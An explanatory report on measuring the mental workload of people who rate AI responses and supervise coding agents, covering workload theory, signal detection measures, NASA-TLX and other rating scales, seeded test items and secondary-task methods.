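# Measuring the cognitive load of people who oversee and rate AI systems

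## What does it mean for an overseer to be overloaded?

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to human factors, the study of people at work with machines. (The NASA-TLX is a self-report questionnaire on workload, and HCI is human-computer interaction.) In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers there wanted to know how much of a pilot's mental capacity flying an automated aircraft took up. The same question now applies to overseers, the people who rate, review, approve or monitor what an AI system produces or does. Some overseers judge a model's answers so that developers can train on the judgments. Others supervise agents, which are AI systems that plan and act by themselves, for instance by editing files or running commands.

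### The jobs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Some of this work is slow, as when a developer studies weeks of output and retrains the system. Load matters most in what the paper calls real-time oversight, where a person has to correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. The demands on a person vary considerably across real-time oversight jobs and the jobs of raters who supply training data.

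In preference annotation, a rater reads two or more AI responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce output people prefer. The job is mostly reading, and the rater has to hold one response in mind while reading the other. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used annotators' mouse movements to record how they read, and found that reading patterns were related to how much annotators agreed with one another.

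A rater who scores a single output has to compare it with a remembered standard, such as what a four out of seven looks like, instead of with a second text. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes a similar distinction in research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare targets. In some watch tasks the target looks different from everything else in view, and in others the watcher has to compare what is in view with something remembered. An early hypothesis was that the memory load wears attention down faster. A later meta-analysis supported the underlying theory only for tasks where targets differ in meaning rather than appearance, and rating AI output resembles those tasks.

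Approving an agent's command takes very little reading, often a single line. It is difficult because the overseer has to recall what the agent was supposed to be doing and work out what the command would change, and the request tends to interrupt other work.

Reviewing finished work, by contrast, means reading a lot of material that somebody else wrote. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and heard the same complaint about agent-written code. Some had started to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

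Watching several agents at once can also overload an overseer. Each agent may need only a glance, but the overseer has to remember several half-finished jobs and resume the right one at each switch. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for people who run coding agents in parallel, asked participants how much mental effort it took to keep track of every agent and how far switching broke their focus.

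One person often does several of these jobs within an hour. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers and divided their supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. The stages affect one another, so careless planning makes review harder.

### Demand, load, effort, fatigue, performance

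Suppose a reviewer has forty agent-written code changes to check between nine and five.

The task demand consists of the forty changes, their length, their difficulty and the deadline. It is the same for every reviewer. Load is how much of a particular reviewer's capacity the work takes up at a given moment. At half past nine this reviewer reads a small change to a module she wrote herself, and her load is low. At eleven she reads a change across nine files she has never opened, and it takes up nearly all her capacity. A new colleague reading the same nine files would have a higher load, although the demand is the same. The international standard ISO 10075-1 makes the same distinction, using "mental stress" for all the external influences that affect a person mentally and "mental strain" for their immediate effect within the person. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation,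 mental workload, and attention* explains that this effect also depends on the person's abilities and experience, so equal stress can produce unequal strain.

Effort is the work the reviewer puts in. When she stops reading every line after lunch and checks only that the tests pass, her effort drops, but the demand is still forty properly reviewed changes. By half past four, fatigue makes her read a change three times, even though it is as simple as the one she reviewed at half past nine. Unlike load, fatigue doesn't go away when an easy item comes up. Performance is the result, meaning how many bad changes she stopped and how many good ones she delayed unnecessarily.

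These do not always change together. A person can keep performance steady for a while by trying harder, so a reviewer who has made no mistakes so far may still be near her limit. People also mix them up when they talk about "workload". In the survey of 203 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Both answers can be true, since developers may have less work to do but find the remaining work harder.

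Researchers also disagree about terminology. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 definitions of mental workload. Some describe the task, some describe the person's effort, and many describe a difference or ratio between the task's demands and the person's capacity. The definition used here is of this last kind and is close to one that *Dual Frequency Head Maps* quotes from Eggemeier and colleagues: the portion of a person's processing capacity "that is actually required to meet system demands." This report uses "cognitive load" to mean the same thing, except where a source separates the two. Babaei and colleagues object to treating the terms as synonyms because they come from different disciplines. *Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate with Electroencephalography* defends the practice because nobody has shown a clear formal difference.

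### One pool of attention or several

Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, proposed that people have a single limited supply of what he called, more or less interchangeably, attention, effort or capacity. A person can split it among activities, and an activity that gets less than it needs falters or fails. The split depends partly on what the person intends and partly on things outside their control. For example, a sudden movement or the sound of one's own name draws attention involuntarily.

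People put more effort into a task as it demands more, up to a limit. Kahneman compared this to a power station that burns more fuel when someone switches on a toaster. But in his model the effort supplied always falls somewhat short of the effort demanded, and the gap widens as the task gets harder. Two tasks can therefore interfere with each other long before their combined demand reaches the limit.

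Kahneman also argued that people choose what to do but have little control over how hard they work at it. He suggested that even if your life depended on remembering four digits for ten seconds, you could not work as hard at that as at multiplying 83 by 27 in your head. In an experiment, he and two colleagues offered people rewards and penalties of either two or ten cents a trial and measured the width of their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Task difficulty had the largest effect on pupil width. The higher stakes had a marginal effect on the easy task and none on the harder one. Kahneman called the study "far from conclusive", and even the higher stakes were small. If he was right, though, telling a reviewer to concentrate harder on a trivial approval prompt will achieve little. Changing the task might do more, for instance by having her write down what the command will alter.

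Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, kept the idea of limited supply and divided it up. In his model two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same resources along four dimensions:

- stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or selecting and carrying out a response)
- code (verbal or spatial)
- modality (seeing or hearing)
- visual channel (sharp central vision, as in reading, or the wider field that guides movement)

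In a simple version of the model, each of the two tasks scores 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. Each dimension on which they overlap adds a point, so the total ranges from 0 to 8.

Someone reading code while answering a colleague's chat messages has a demand score of 3 if the code is rated difficult and the messages easy. Both tasks are verbal, require perception and thought, and need the eyes in sharp focus, so they overlap on all four dimensions and the total is 7. If the colleague talks instead of typing, the tasks no longer overlap in modality or visual channel, and the total falls to 5. On a strict single-pool view, the switch to speech would change nothing, provided the spoken messages were as demanding as the typed ones. Kahneman's view was less strict, because he accepted that tasks also interfere when they need the same mechanism, as when someone tries to read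 two screens at once.

The evidence favours dividing the pool of mental resources to some degree. *Dual-Task Performance* reports a standing criticism of the single-pool view, that interference between two tasks often depends on the particular processes involved. Wickens describes a test of the model in a driving simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and a second task that drivers either heard or saw in one of two places. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how well drivers responded to hazards and 92% of the variation in the second task. It failed to predict lane keeping, partly because drivers prioritised it over the second task. The model's scores can rank arrangements of tasks from better to worse, but they can't establish whether a given arrangement is safe. For someone who reads code without interruptions, the number of pools hardly matters.

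Reading code with an AI assistant is similar to the code-and-messages case, and it adds the work of dealing with the assistant. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, 2026), developers responded to signals they felt on the skin while reading code. Their responses were 11.2% slower when the assistant was available, a sign that they had less spare capacity, but they did not rate their workload any higher.

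Wickens also defines overload fairly exactly, as the point where demand exceeds a person's capacity and performance breaks down. Below that point, the person has spare capacity for surprises. Human factors researchers call the boundary the red line, although they have no common scale for locating it. Longo and colleagues point out that nearly all the definitions they collected leave out overload. Overload is also awkward to express as a share of capacity, because a share cannot exceed 100%. An overseer is overloaded when the task would need more than their full capacity. The red line also varies with the person. *The effect of multitasking on the communication skill and clinical skills*, a study of medical students, describes it as a balance of the task's demands, the operator's effort and the operator's expertise, so a task that someone normally completes can overload them when they are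 tired, or overload a novice who takes over.

### Too little to do

Capacity can also shrink when a person has too little to do. Kahneman's example was a schoolboy made drowsy by his teacher's talking, who "has less attention to pay" rather than attending to the wrong thing. A dull task lets arousal fall, and less capacity is available at low arousal than at moderately high arousal. According to a later theory of malleable attentional resources, described by Longo and colleagues, people perform badly when underloaded because their capacity contracts when demand is low.

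Underload is a real possibility in oversight, where Park and colleagues found waiting common enough to treat it as a separate stage. Someone who has watched an agent do routine work for an hour may have little capacity available when it proposes something dangerous, so even a decision that is not especially hard could overload them. Reducing demand therefore does not always make oversight safer, and a low workload rating from someone watching a quiet screen is weak evidence that they are not at risk of overload.

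### Sensitivity and criterion

High load doesn't necessarily harm someone's judgment, so the harm has to be measured separately. The obvious measure, the share of bad items caught, can be misleading, and signal detection theory supplies a better one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

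The theory supposes that every item raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Bad items raise more on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags whatever passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that bad and good items raise, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point between the two groups. Zero means no leaning either way, and a positive value means reluctance to flag. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. With H for the share of bad items flagged, F for the share of good items flagged, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve:

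d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose our reviewer flags 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones in the morning. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, her sensitivity is about 2.1 and her criterion about 0.2. In the afternoon she catches only half the bad changes. Whether her sensitivity fell, her criterion rose, or both depends on what share of the good changes she flags that afternoon.

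| | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Afternoon, if she has grown reluctant to flag | 50% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Afternoon, if she tells good from bad less well | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 |

With 100 bad changes and 900 good ones, the reluctant reviewer misses 50 bad changes where the morning reviewer missed 20, and holds up 9 good ones instead of 90. She can still tell bad changes from good ones at least as well as before, but she wants more evidence before she objects. A manager who counted only catches would see the same fall on both afternoons and could easily choose the wrong remedy. In factories, quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion. The remedies based on this diagnosis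 would have failed if the inspectors had been losing sensitivity.

The small rise in d′ from 2.1 to 2.3 in the table is not evidence of improvement, because d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for good and bad items. We can test that assumption with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no flags.

In preference annotation, a rater must choose one of two responses, so there is no threshold to set. If the rater doesn't favour a position on the screen, the share of correct choices measures sensitivity directly. Under the same assumptions about the curves, a rater with a d′ of 2.1 picks the better response about 93% of the time.

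## How do people rate their own mental workload?

Researchers usually measure people's mental workload by asking them to rate it. Most use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland designed with pilots in mind and described in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988). It is now widely used outside aviation. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a tenth of the papers at the 2024 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

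### Six scales and fifteen choices

Hart and Staveland found that the obvious question, how high was your workload, worked badly. People gave very different answers about the same task, with a standard deviation often as large as half the average. One person might be thinking of time pressure and another of how hard they had tried. So Hart and Staveland split the question up. They collected ratings of ten possible factors in 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to simulated flight, and settled on six scales:

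- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required
- physical demand: how much physical activity it required
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- performance: how successful the person thinks they were, from good (0) to poor (100)
- effort: how hard the person had to work to perform at that level
- frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed the person felt

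The person marks a point on a line for each scale, usually after the task, and the mark becomes a number from 0 to 100. This takes less than a minute.

The person then compares the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks from each pair the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, the sum of the weights.

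Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example fills in the questionnaire after a morning of agent-written code changes.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 985 |

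Her weighted score is 985 / 15, or about 66. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and use the plain average, called the raw TLX, which is 300 / 6 = 50. Some who study people at computers also drop the physical scale, since desk work takes little exertion, which makes her score 295 / 5 = 59. The same answers can produce any of these three scores, so a published score means little unless the researchers say which version they used.

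In a later test with six men and 13 tasks, the six ratings accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in how the men rated their overall workload. This suggests that the six questions cover most of what people mean by workload, but it can't show that people judge their own load correctly, because the overall rating was also a self-report.

The six NASA-TLX subscales don't include fatigue. Hart and Staveland tested it but dropped it because fatigue ratings were mostly unrelated to workload ratings. Researchers who want to know how tired a reviewer is have to ask separately.

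### Are the weights worth collecting?

In its manual for the first computer version, NASA told experimenters to collect the weights after people had some experience of the task, and to collect a new set for each distinctly different kind of task. By that rule, someone who both compares AI responses and approves agent commands needs two sets. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, instead describes people supplying the weights at the start of a study, according to what workload means to them personally. Hart and Staveland had already tried weights of that kind, and found that people's scores became more alike but hardly any more sensitive to changes in difficulty.

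Hart found 29 studies that compared raw with weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick." Babaei and colleagues recommend the raw version and call the range of the weights arbitrary. If someone chooses consistently among the 15 pairs of scales, the weights are always 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale then makes up a third of the score and the bottom one is left out, so even a reviewer whose load is almost entirely mental can't give mental demand more than a third of the weight.

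Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) defend the weights in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*. Participants did one chart-reading task, rated it on some version of NASA-TLX, and then used the full version to rate that questionnaire. Among people who compared the pairs one at a time, the average score for the chart task was 65 with weights and 52 without. A group that never saw the pairs averaged 50. The pairs roughly doubled the median time, from 81 to 156 seconds, and median frustration with the questionnaire was 70, against 40 for the short version. They conclude that weights add a personal dimension to the data, and that putting all 15 pairs on one page would make them less annoying.

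Only 20 people finished the study, though, which is too few to settle the matter. Seven had the full version, ten the raw version and three the single page. Weighting also raises the score whenever people rate highly the same scales they choose as important, as our reviewer did, so the higher weighted score isn't a sign of better measurement.

The case for dropping the physical demand scale is better. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) analysed 711 sets of ratings from 20 fighter pilots after simulator missions. Leaving out physical demand barely changed how the missions ranked by workload (a rank correlation of 0.98 with the full raw score), though some of this agreement is automatic because the two scores share five of the six scales. Going by the averages reported for each scale, however, leaving it out would raise the typical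 raw score from about 43 to about 49. A team can therefore safely drop the scale to compare its own reviewers, but it can't then compare their scores with published six-scale scores.

### Other scales

*A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload* (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reviews the alternatives to NASA-TLX for the US Army, which wanted to monitor helicopter pilots. Several of these alternatives fit some oversight jobs better.

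A single question about mental effort is probably the most practical measure for preference annotation, where items come quickly. Education researchers usually use Paas's scale, which has nine answers from "very, very low" to "very, very high" mental effort. On the similar Rating Scale Mental Effort, which Vogl and colleagues describe, people mark a point on a 150-millimetre line with labels such as "some effort". One argument for these scales is that people can judge the effort they invested more easily than something as abstract as "mental demand". But a reviewer who has stopped reading every line will truthfully report low effort, and a manager could mistake that for a sign that the work was easy.

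The Bedford scale suits people who watch agents and have to be ready for surprises. It is a decision tree in which people first answer whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable and whether it was satisfactory, and then pick one of ten levels described mostly in terms of spare capacity. Its weakness is that one person may take "spare capacity" to mean extra time and another an unoccupied hand. The Malvern Capacity Estimate is more concrete. Air traffic controllers use it to estimate how much more or less traffic they could have handled, from 100% less to 100% more. Somebody supervising six coding agents could answer the same question about agents, although Hart warns that anyone who adapts a scale has to validate the new version.

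With the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), people rate time load, mental effort and psychological stress as low, medium or high. Beforehand, they rank 27 cards, one for each combination of ratings, by workload. Researchers use each person's ranking to convert their ratings into a personal scale with roughly equal steps. Hart and Staveland, who were promoting a rival method, objected that three levels are too coarse, since most tasks fall in the middle and people avoid the extremes. Vogl and colleagues think the procedure is too slow for operational use. SWAT might suit a small study of long code reviews in which the researchers care about the spacing between scores, but it is too demanding for reviewers to use daily.

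All of these are normally filled in after the work. Instantaneous Self-Assessment, developed for air traffic controllers, is filled in during it. A light comes on every two minutes and the controller presses a key from 1 (very low workload) to 5 (very high). Vogl and colleagues report that it is thought to be among the least distracting ways to ask about workload during a task. That may be true for someone watching a screen of agents, but a reviewer halfway through a nine-file change would lose her place. *Workload Profiles* objects more generally that frequent self-ratings disrupt the work, and proposes estimating load continuously without asking. For approvals and annotations, a simple compromise is to ask between items.

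### One rating for a whole shift

Load changes from minute to minute, so a person might be rating any of several things. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates them. Peak load is the highest level reached during the task. Accumulated load is the area under the curve of load over time, and average load is that area divided by the length of the task.

Here are three shifts a reviewer might work, with accumulated load expressed as the equivalent number of hours at full capacity:

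| Shift | Peak | Average | Accumulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hours at 50% of capacity | 50% | 50% | 4 hours |
| Six hours at 35% and two at 95% | 95% | 50% | 4 hours |
| Four hours at 60% | 60% | 60% | 2.4 hours |

During the second shift she was close to overload for two hours, and a new interruption could easily have overloaded her. An average doesn't show this. The remedies also differ, since spreading out the hardest changes lowers the peak, while a shorter shift lowers the accumulated load. Xie and Salvendy argue that a single rating reflects all three quantities, and nobody knows in what proportions. If the reviewer answers "65" at five o'clock, her manager can't tell which of these days she had.

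Memory also makes workload ratings less accurate. Hart and Staveland point out that each moment's experience replaces the last, and that people can later rate only what they remember. At the end of a shift, they may remember only the last hour and whatever went wrong.

Asking people to rate their workload more often helps show how it changes during a task. In *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, people did several tasks at once in three four-minute blocks, the first and last easy and the middle one hard. They rated themselves every two minutes, and the averages were 3.1, 3.3, 5.3, 6.1, 2.9 and 2.7. (The scale must have had more than the usual five points.) NASA-TLX scores for the three blocks were 57, 77 and 52. Both measures were higher in the hard block, but only the repeated ratings showed that load kept rising during it.

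A single round of questions after a task can also show how workload varied during it. With the Crew Status Survey, a seven-point scale, aircrew rate their highest and average load separately. NASA's manual suggests playing back a recording of the task and stopping after each segment for a rating. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, these ratings correlated highly with ratings given during the task. A screen recording of a review session would serve the same purpose, though watching it would take the reviewer extra time.

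### What the numbers can't support

If one review queue scores 80 for workload and another scores 60, it is meaningless to say that the first causes 33% more workload.

Comparing scores by percentage requires a true zero, which NASA-TLX doesn't have. Grier (2015), whose review Babaei and colleagues summarise, found two groups who had done nothing but wait and still scored 12.0 and 14.8. If we count from 12 instead of 0, the same two queues differ by 42%. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that their numbers were not a ratio scale and might not even have equal intervals.

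Estes (2015) found evidence that the intervals are unequal. As load increases, ratings follow an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A modest rise in load can therefore change a rating a lot in the middle of the scale and hardly at all near the top. This is a problem for studying oversight, because overload happens near the top. A reviewer whose rating goes from 85 to 90 may have taken on much more extra load than one whose rating goes from 50 to 55. Averaging the ratings has the same problem. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* points out that nobody had checked whether it makes sense to weight or average ratings on the six scales.

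People make simpler mistakes with the performance scale, because 100 means poor performance, while on the other five scales a high number means more of the thing named. Someone who did very well and marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to her raw score. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suspect that this kind of confusion caused the wide spread of performance ratings in their study, and they recommend keeping the definitions on screen. Overseers' performance ratings are also partly guesses, because a reviewer seldom learns straight away that she approved a bad change.

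NASA-TLX also has no single standard form. Babaei and colleagues found two versions on NASA's own website, one with scales from "low" to "high" and the other from "very low" to "very high". Hart and Staveland found that people rated their workload 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, although the tasks ranked in almost the same order. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in how the scales look and how researchers round the marks may bias results. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, gives NASA-TLX 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing a scale.

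Hart notes that workload ratings can also shift when a very different task comes just beforehand, and that people adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks they meet. An annotator who moves from violent content to recipe suggestions may report a lower workload for the recipes than someone who has worked only on recipes. Hart and Staveland addressed this by having everybody first rate a reference task similar to the real work. An organisation could have all its reviewers start by rating the workload of the same code change.

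Even a carefully measured score has to be compared with others to tell whether it is high. Hertzum (2021) reviewed NASA-TLX values in 556 papers and found them spread symmetrically around an average of 42. The 1,173 scores that Grier collected from 237 papers ranged from about 6 to 88.5. Our reviewer's raw score of 50 is therefore a little above average. But typical values varied with the field, the technology, the region and whether the study took place in a laboratory, and both reviews were published before anyone supervised coding agents for a living. Scores from people in the same occupation are a more useful comparison, such as those Hertzum (2021) compiled for clinicians in a separate review. An average also reflects only what researchers have happened to study, not the point where people become overloaded. Hart thought the field was "a long way from defining a useful 'redline'" for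 NASA-TLX.

### Forecasting ratings by simulation

Asking people to rate their workload takes their time, and they can only answer once the work exists. Kuo and colleagues tested whether an AI model could predict the ratings in advance. They had 162 people do one of three jobs: write an email from an attachment, buy things on a mock shopping site, or solve a mystery by getting files from a chatbot. Each person did a plain version, a more complex version and a badly presented version. In the badly presented chatbot task, the bot restated every request and summarised files it had just shown. That alone raised the average raw score from 46 to 52.

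Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. Its ratings correlated best with people's, at up to 0.83, when the researchers told it to imagine being a human and had it carry out the task first. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because it covers all six scales, and a model can get much of it by rating office work as mentally but not physically demanding.

The model's scores were often far from people's own ratings. People averaged 48 on the plain email task and the model 10, and on the plain chatbot task the averages were 46 and 17. The two agreed only on the plain shopping task, at about 20 each. The email and chatbot tasks are text-based and are closest to reviewing AI output. A statistical correction brought the model's scores much closer to people's, but Kuo and colleagues fitted it to the same scores they checked it against.

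The model correctly predicted that both altered versions would be harder than the plain one, but not which would be worse. Shoppers found bad presentation clearly more demanding than added complexity, while the model predicted the opposite. It also reversed people's order for emails, where people reported only a slight difference, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 made the same reversal. Kuo and colleagues therefore suggest using such forecasts to compare a task with its earlier version, and advise caution when comparing two different changes. For example, a forecast might indicate that a new approval screen will add load, but the team would still need to ask its reviewers whether to fix the cluttered layout or the number of files first.

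## What do errors, spare capacity and time reveal about load?

People can only report load that they notice and remember, so researchers also look at what people do. Overload should make a reviewer miss more bad changes, respond more slowly to extra tasks and run short of time. But each of these can also happen for other reasons.

### Seeded items

Counting an overseer's mistakes requires knowing the right answers, and in ordinary oversight usually nobody knows them. One solution is to mix seeded items, which are cases with a known right answer, into the normal work without announcing them.

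Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection (TIP). The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

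A screener's score is normally the hit rate, the share of fictional threats caught. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared 1.2 million threat image projection results from 728 screeners at a European airport with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional ones. The score can therefore be used to rank screeners or compare periods, but someone who scores 90% would probably catch fewer than 90% of real bombs.

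Seeded items can also reveal load when results are compared between periods. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study of threat image projection (TIP) data in which, when workload was high, the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports no decline over an hour in a simulation with professional screeners, so time at the screen alone may not be enough to cause one.

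Seeded items appear too rarely to measure one reviewer's load on a given morning. The average screener in the airport data saw 345 fictional threats in six months, and Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 per person for a modestly reliable score. A manager would have to pool results across many reviewers or many weeks and compare busy hours with quiet ones.

The airport's seeds were also all threats, so a lower hit rate could mean either lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they had no count of false alarms. The system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which were rejected for things like oversized liquids. Some TIP systems insert images of whole bags, so airports can plant harmless ones too. An organisation that seeds bad code changes should also seed some good ones, so that it can count false alarms.

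### Seeds that look like seeds

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to judge 600 TIP images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some images, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was in a place where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

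Someone screening for weapons who recognises the fakes by their look can score well without searching for weapons, probably even when overloaded. The same could happen with planted code changes. If the agent always writes long descriptions and the planted change has a short one, reviewers will learn to spot it by its length. A good planted change arrives through the usual queue, in the agent's usual style, and contains a mistake the agent might make. The system also has to stop the change from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

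Seeds also have to be hard enough that some people miss them, because a seed that everybody catches is no use for measuring load. Over four years, the average hit rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose to around 90%, and screeners' scores bunched together near the top. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

Crowdsourcing has its own version of seeded items, called gold questions. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, point out that people tend to use crowdsourcing where right answers are hard to get. This makes good gold questions expensive, and if the pool is small, workers see the same ones again and flag them. Requesters are probably also tempted to use only clear-cut cases, which in preference annotation would mean pairs where one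 response is obviously worse, and an overloaded rater could still get those right.

### Seeds that come too often

If every third item contained a planted error, results would accumulate quickly, but the reviewer's job would change, because how common bad items are strongly affects how readily people report them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons between searches where targets were rare (1% to 30% of items) and searches where about half the items had one. People were far more reluctant to report rare targets, with an average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity barely changed. Smaller studies showed larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people received feedback after every item, probably because the feedback kept reminding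 them how rare the targets were.

Planting targets very frequently to measure load would also add to it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of screening images. In one, two people read every image, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other, one person read each image, but the researchers planted enough extra targets to raise that figure to 44%. They told participants about the planted targets because a clinic could not easily deceive its radiologists. When the targets were imitation tumours, planting more of them led to more correct detections and more false alarms, while sensitivity (the ability to tell images with targets from those without) stayed about the same. When the targets were letters, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under the two-reader method.

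Airports usually plant fictional threats in 1% to 4% of bags, partly to change screeners' behaviour, because real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting them. But Buser and colleagues mention a drawback of the instant feedback. Screeners who only ever meet fictional threats may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the threat they suspected wasn't planted. A code reviewer could make the same mistake on learning that a suspicious change "wasn't a test".

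Changing how often targets appear can also make d′ misleading. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* varied the frequency and found that a related measure, dₐ, was more valid for X-ray screening. It allows for bad items that vary more in how suspicious they look than good ones do:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

H and F are again the shares of bad and good items flagged. The new term, s, is the spread of suspicion among good items divided by the spread among bad ones, and it was about 0.6 for the X-ray images. The reviewer who grew reluctant to flag in the afternoon had a slight rise in d′, from 2.1 to 2.3. If s were 0.6 for code changes too, her dₐ would have fallen from about 2.0 to 1.7. Estimating s for code review would require graded ratings from code reviewers.

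Telling people their results also changes how they perform. Hettiachchi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to draw a box around every face in photographs with 1 to 14 faces. The more faces there were, the less accurate the boxes and the more faces people missed. Load may explain this, but so may pay, because workers earned the same for a photograph with 14 faces as for one with eight. When the researchers paid by the face instead, average accuracy was lower, at 69.1 out of 100 compared with 73.7. Of the first set of remedies they tried, only "visible gold" helped. It showed workers their results immediately after each gold question, and accuracy rose to 75.5. This feedback is useful for collecting good data, but its effect on accuracy is a reason to withhold results when measuring how people perform under their normal load.

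### Spare capacity

As load rises, people can avoid mistakes for a while by working harder. A secondary task is meant to show their spare capacity shrinking before mistakes appear. They do the main work as usual and also respond to a very simple signal. Because only spare capacity goes to the signal, slow or missed responses suggest a high load.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a review of research on air traffic control and remote piloting, also describes the reverse arrangement, in which people have to keep up the secondary task while the researcher measures how much the main one suffers. This method shouldn't be used on live approvals, because the approvals would be the task that suffers.

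Driving researchers have standardised one secondary task, the detection response task, as ISO 17488. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), the task is mainly meant for measuring how activities such as operating a media player affect a driver's attention. The standard calls those activities the secondary tasks, which makes the detection task a third. In the procedure described in *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018), drivers get a signal every three to five seconds and press a button attached to a finger. The signal can be a light or a vibration on the skin. It lasts one second or until the person responds, according to TU Darmstadt, a German university that uses the test. A press counts if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts; anything faster is too quick to be a real reaction. The researcher then examines response times and the share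 of signals answered.

Suppose our reviewer takes 300 milliseconds to respond to a signal when she has nothing else to do, 400 while reading a one-file change and 550 while reading the change across nine files. She also misses a tenth of the signals while reading the larger change, which clearly leaves her less spare capacity. The larger change adds two and a half times as much delay as the smaller one (250 milliseconds rather than 100), but this doesn't show that it uses two and a half times as much capacity, because there is no known way to convert milliseconds into shares of capacity.

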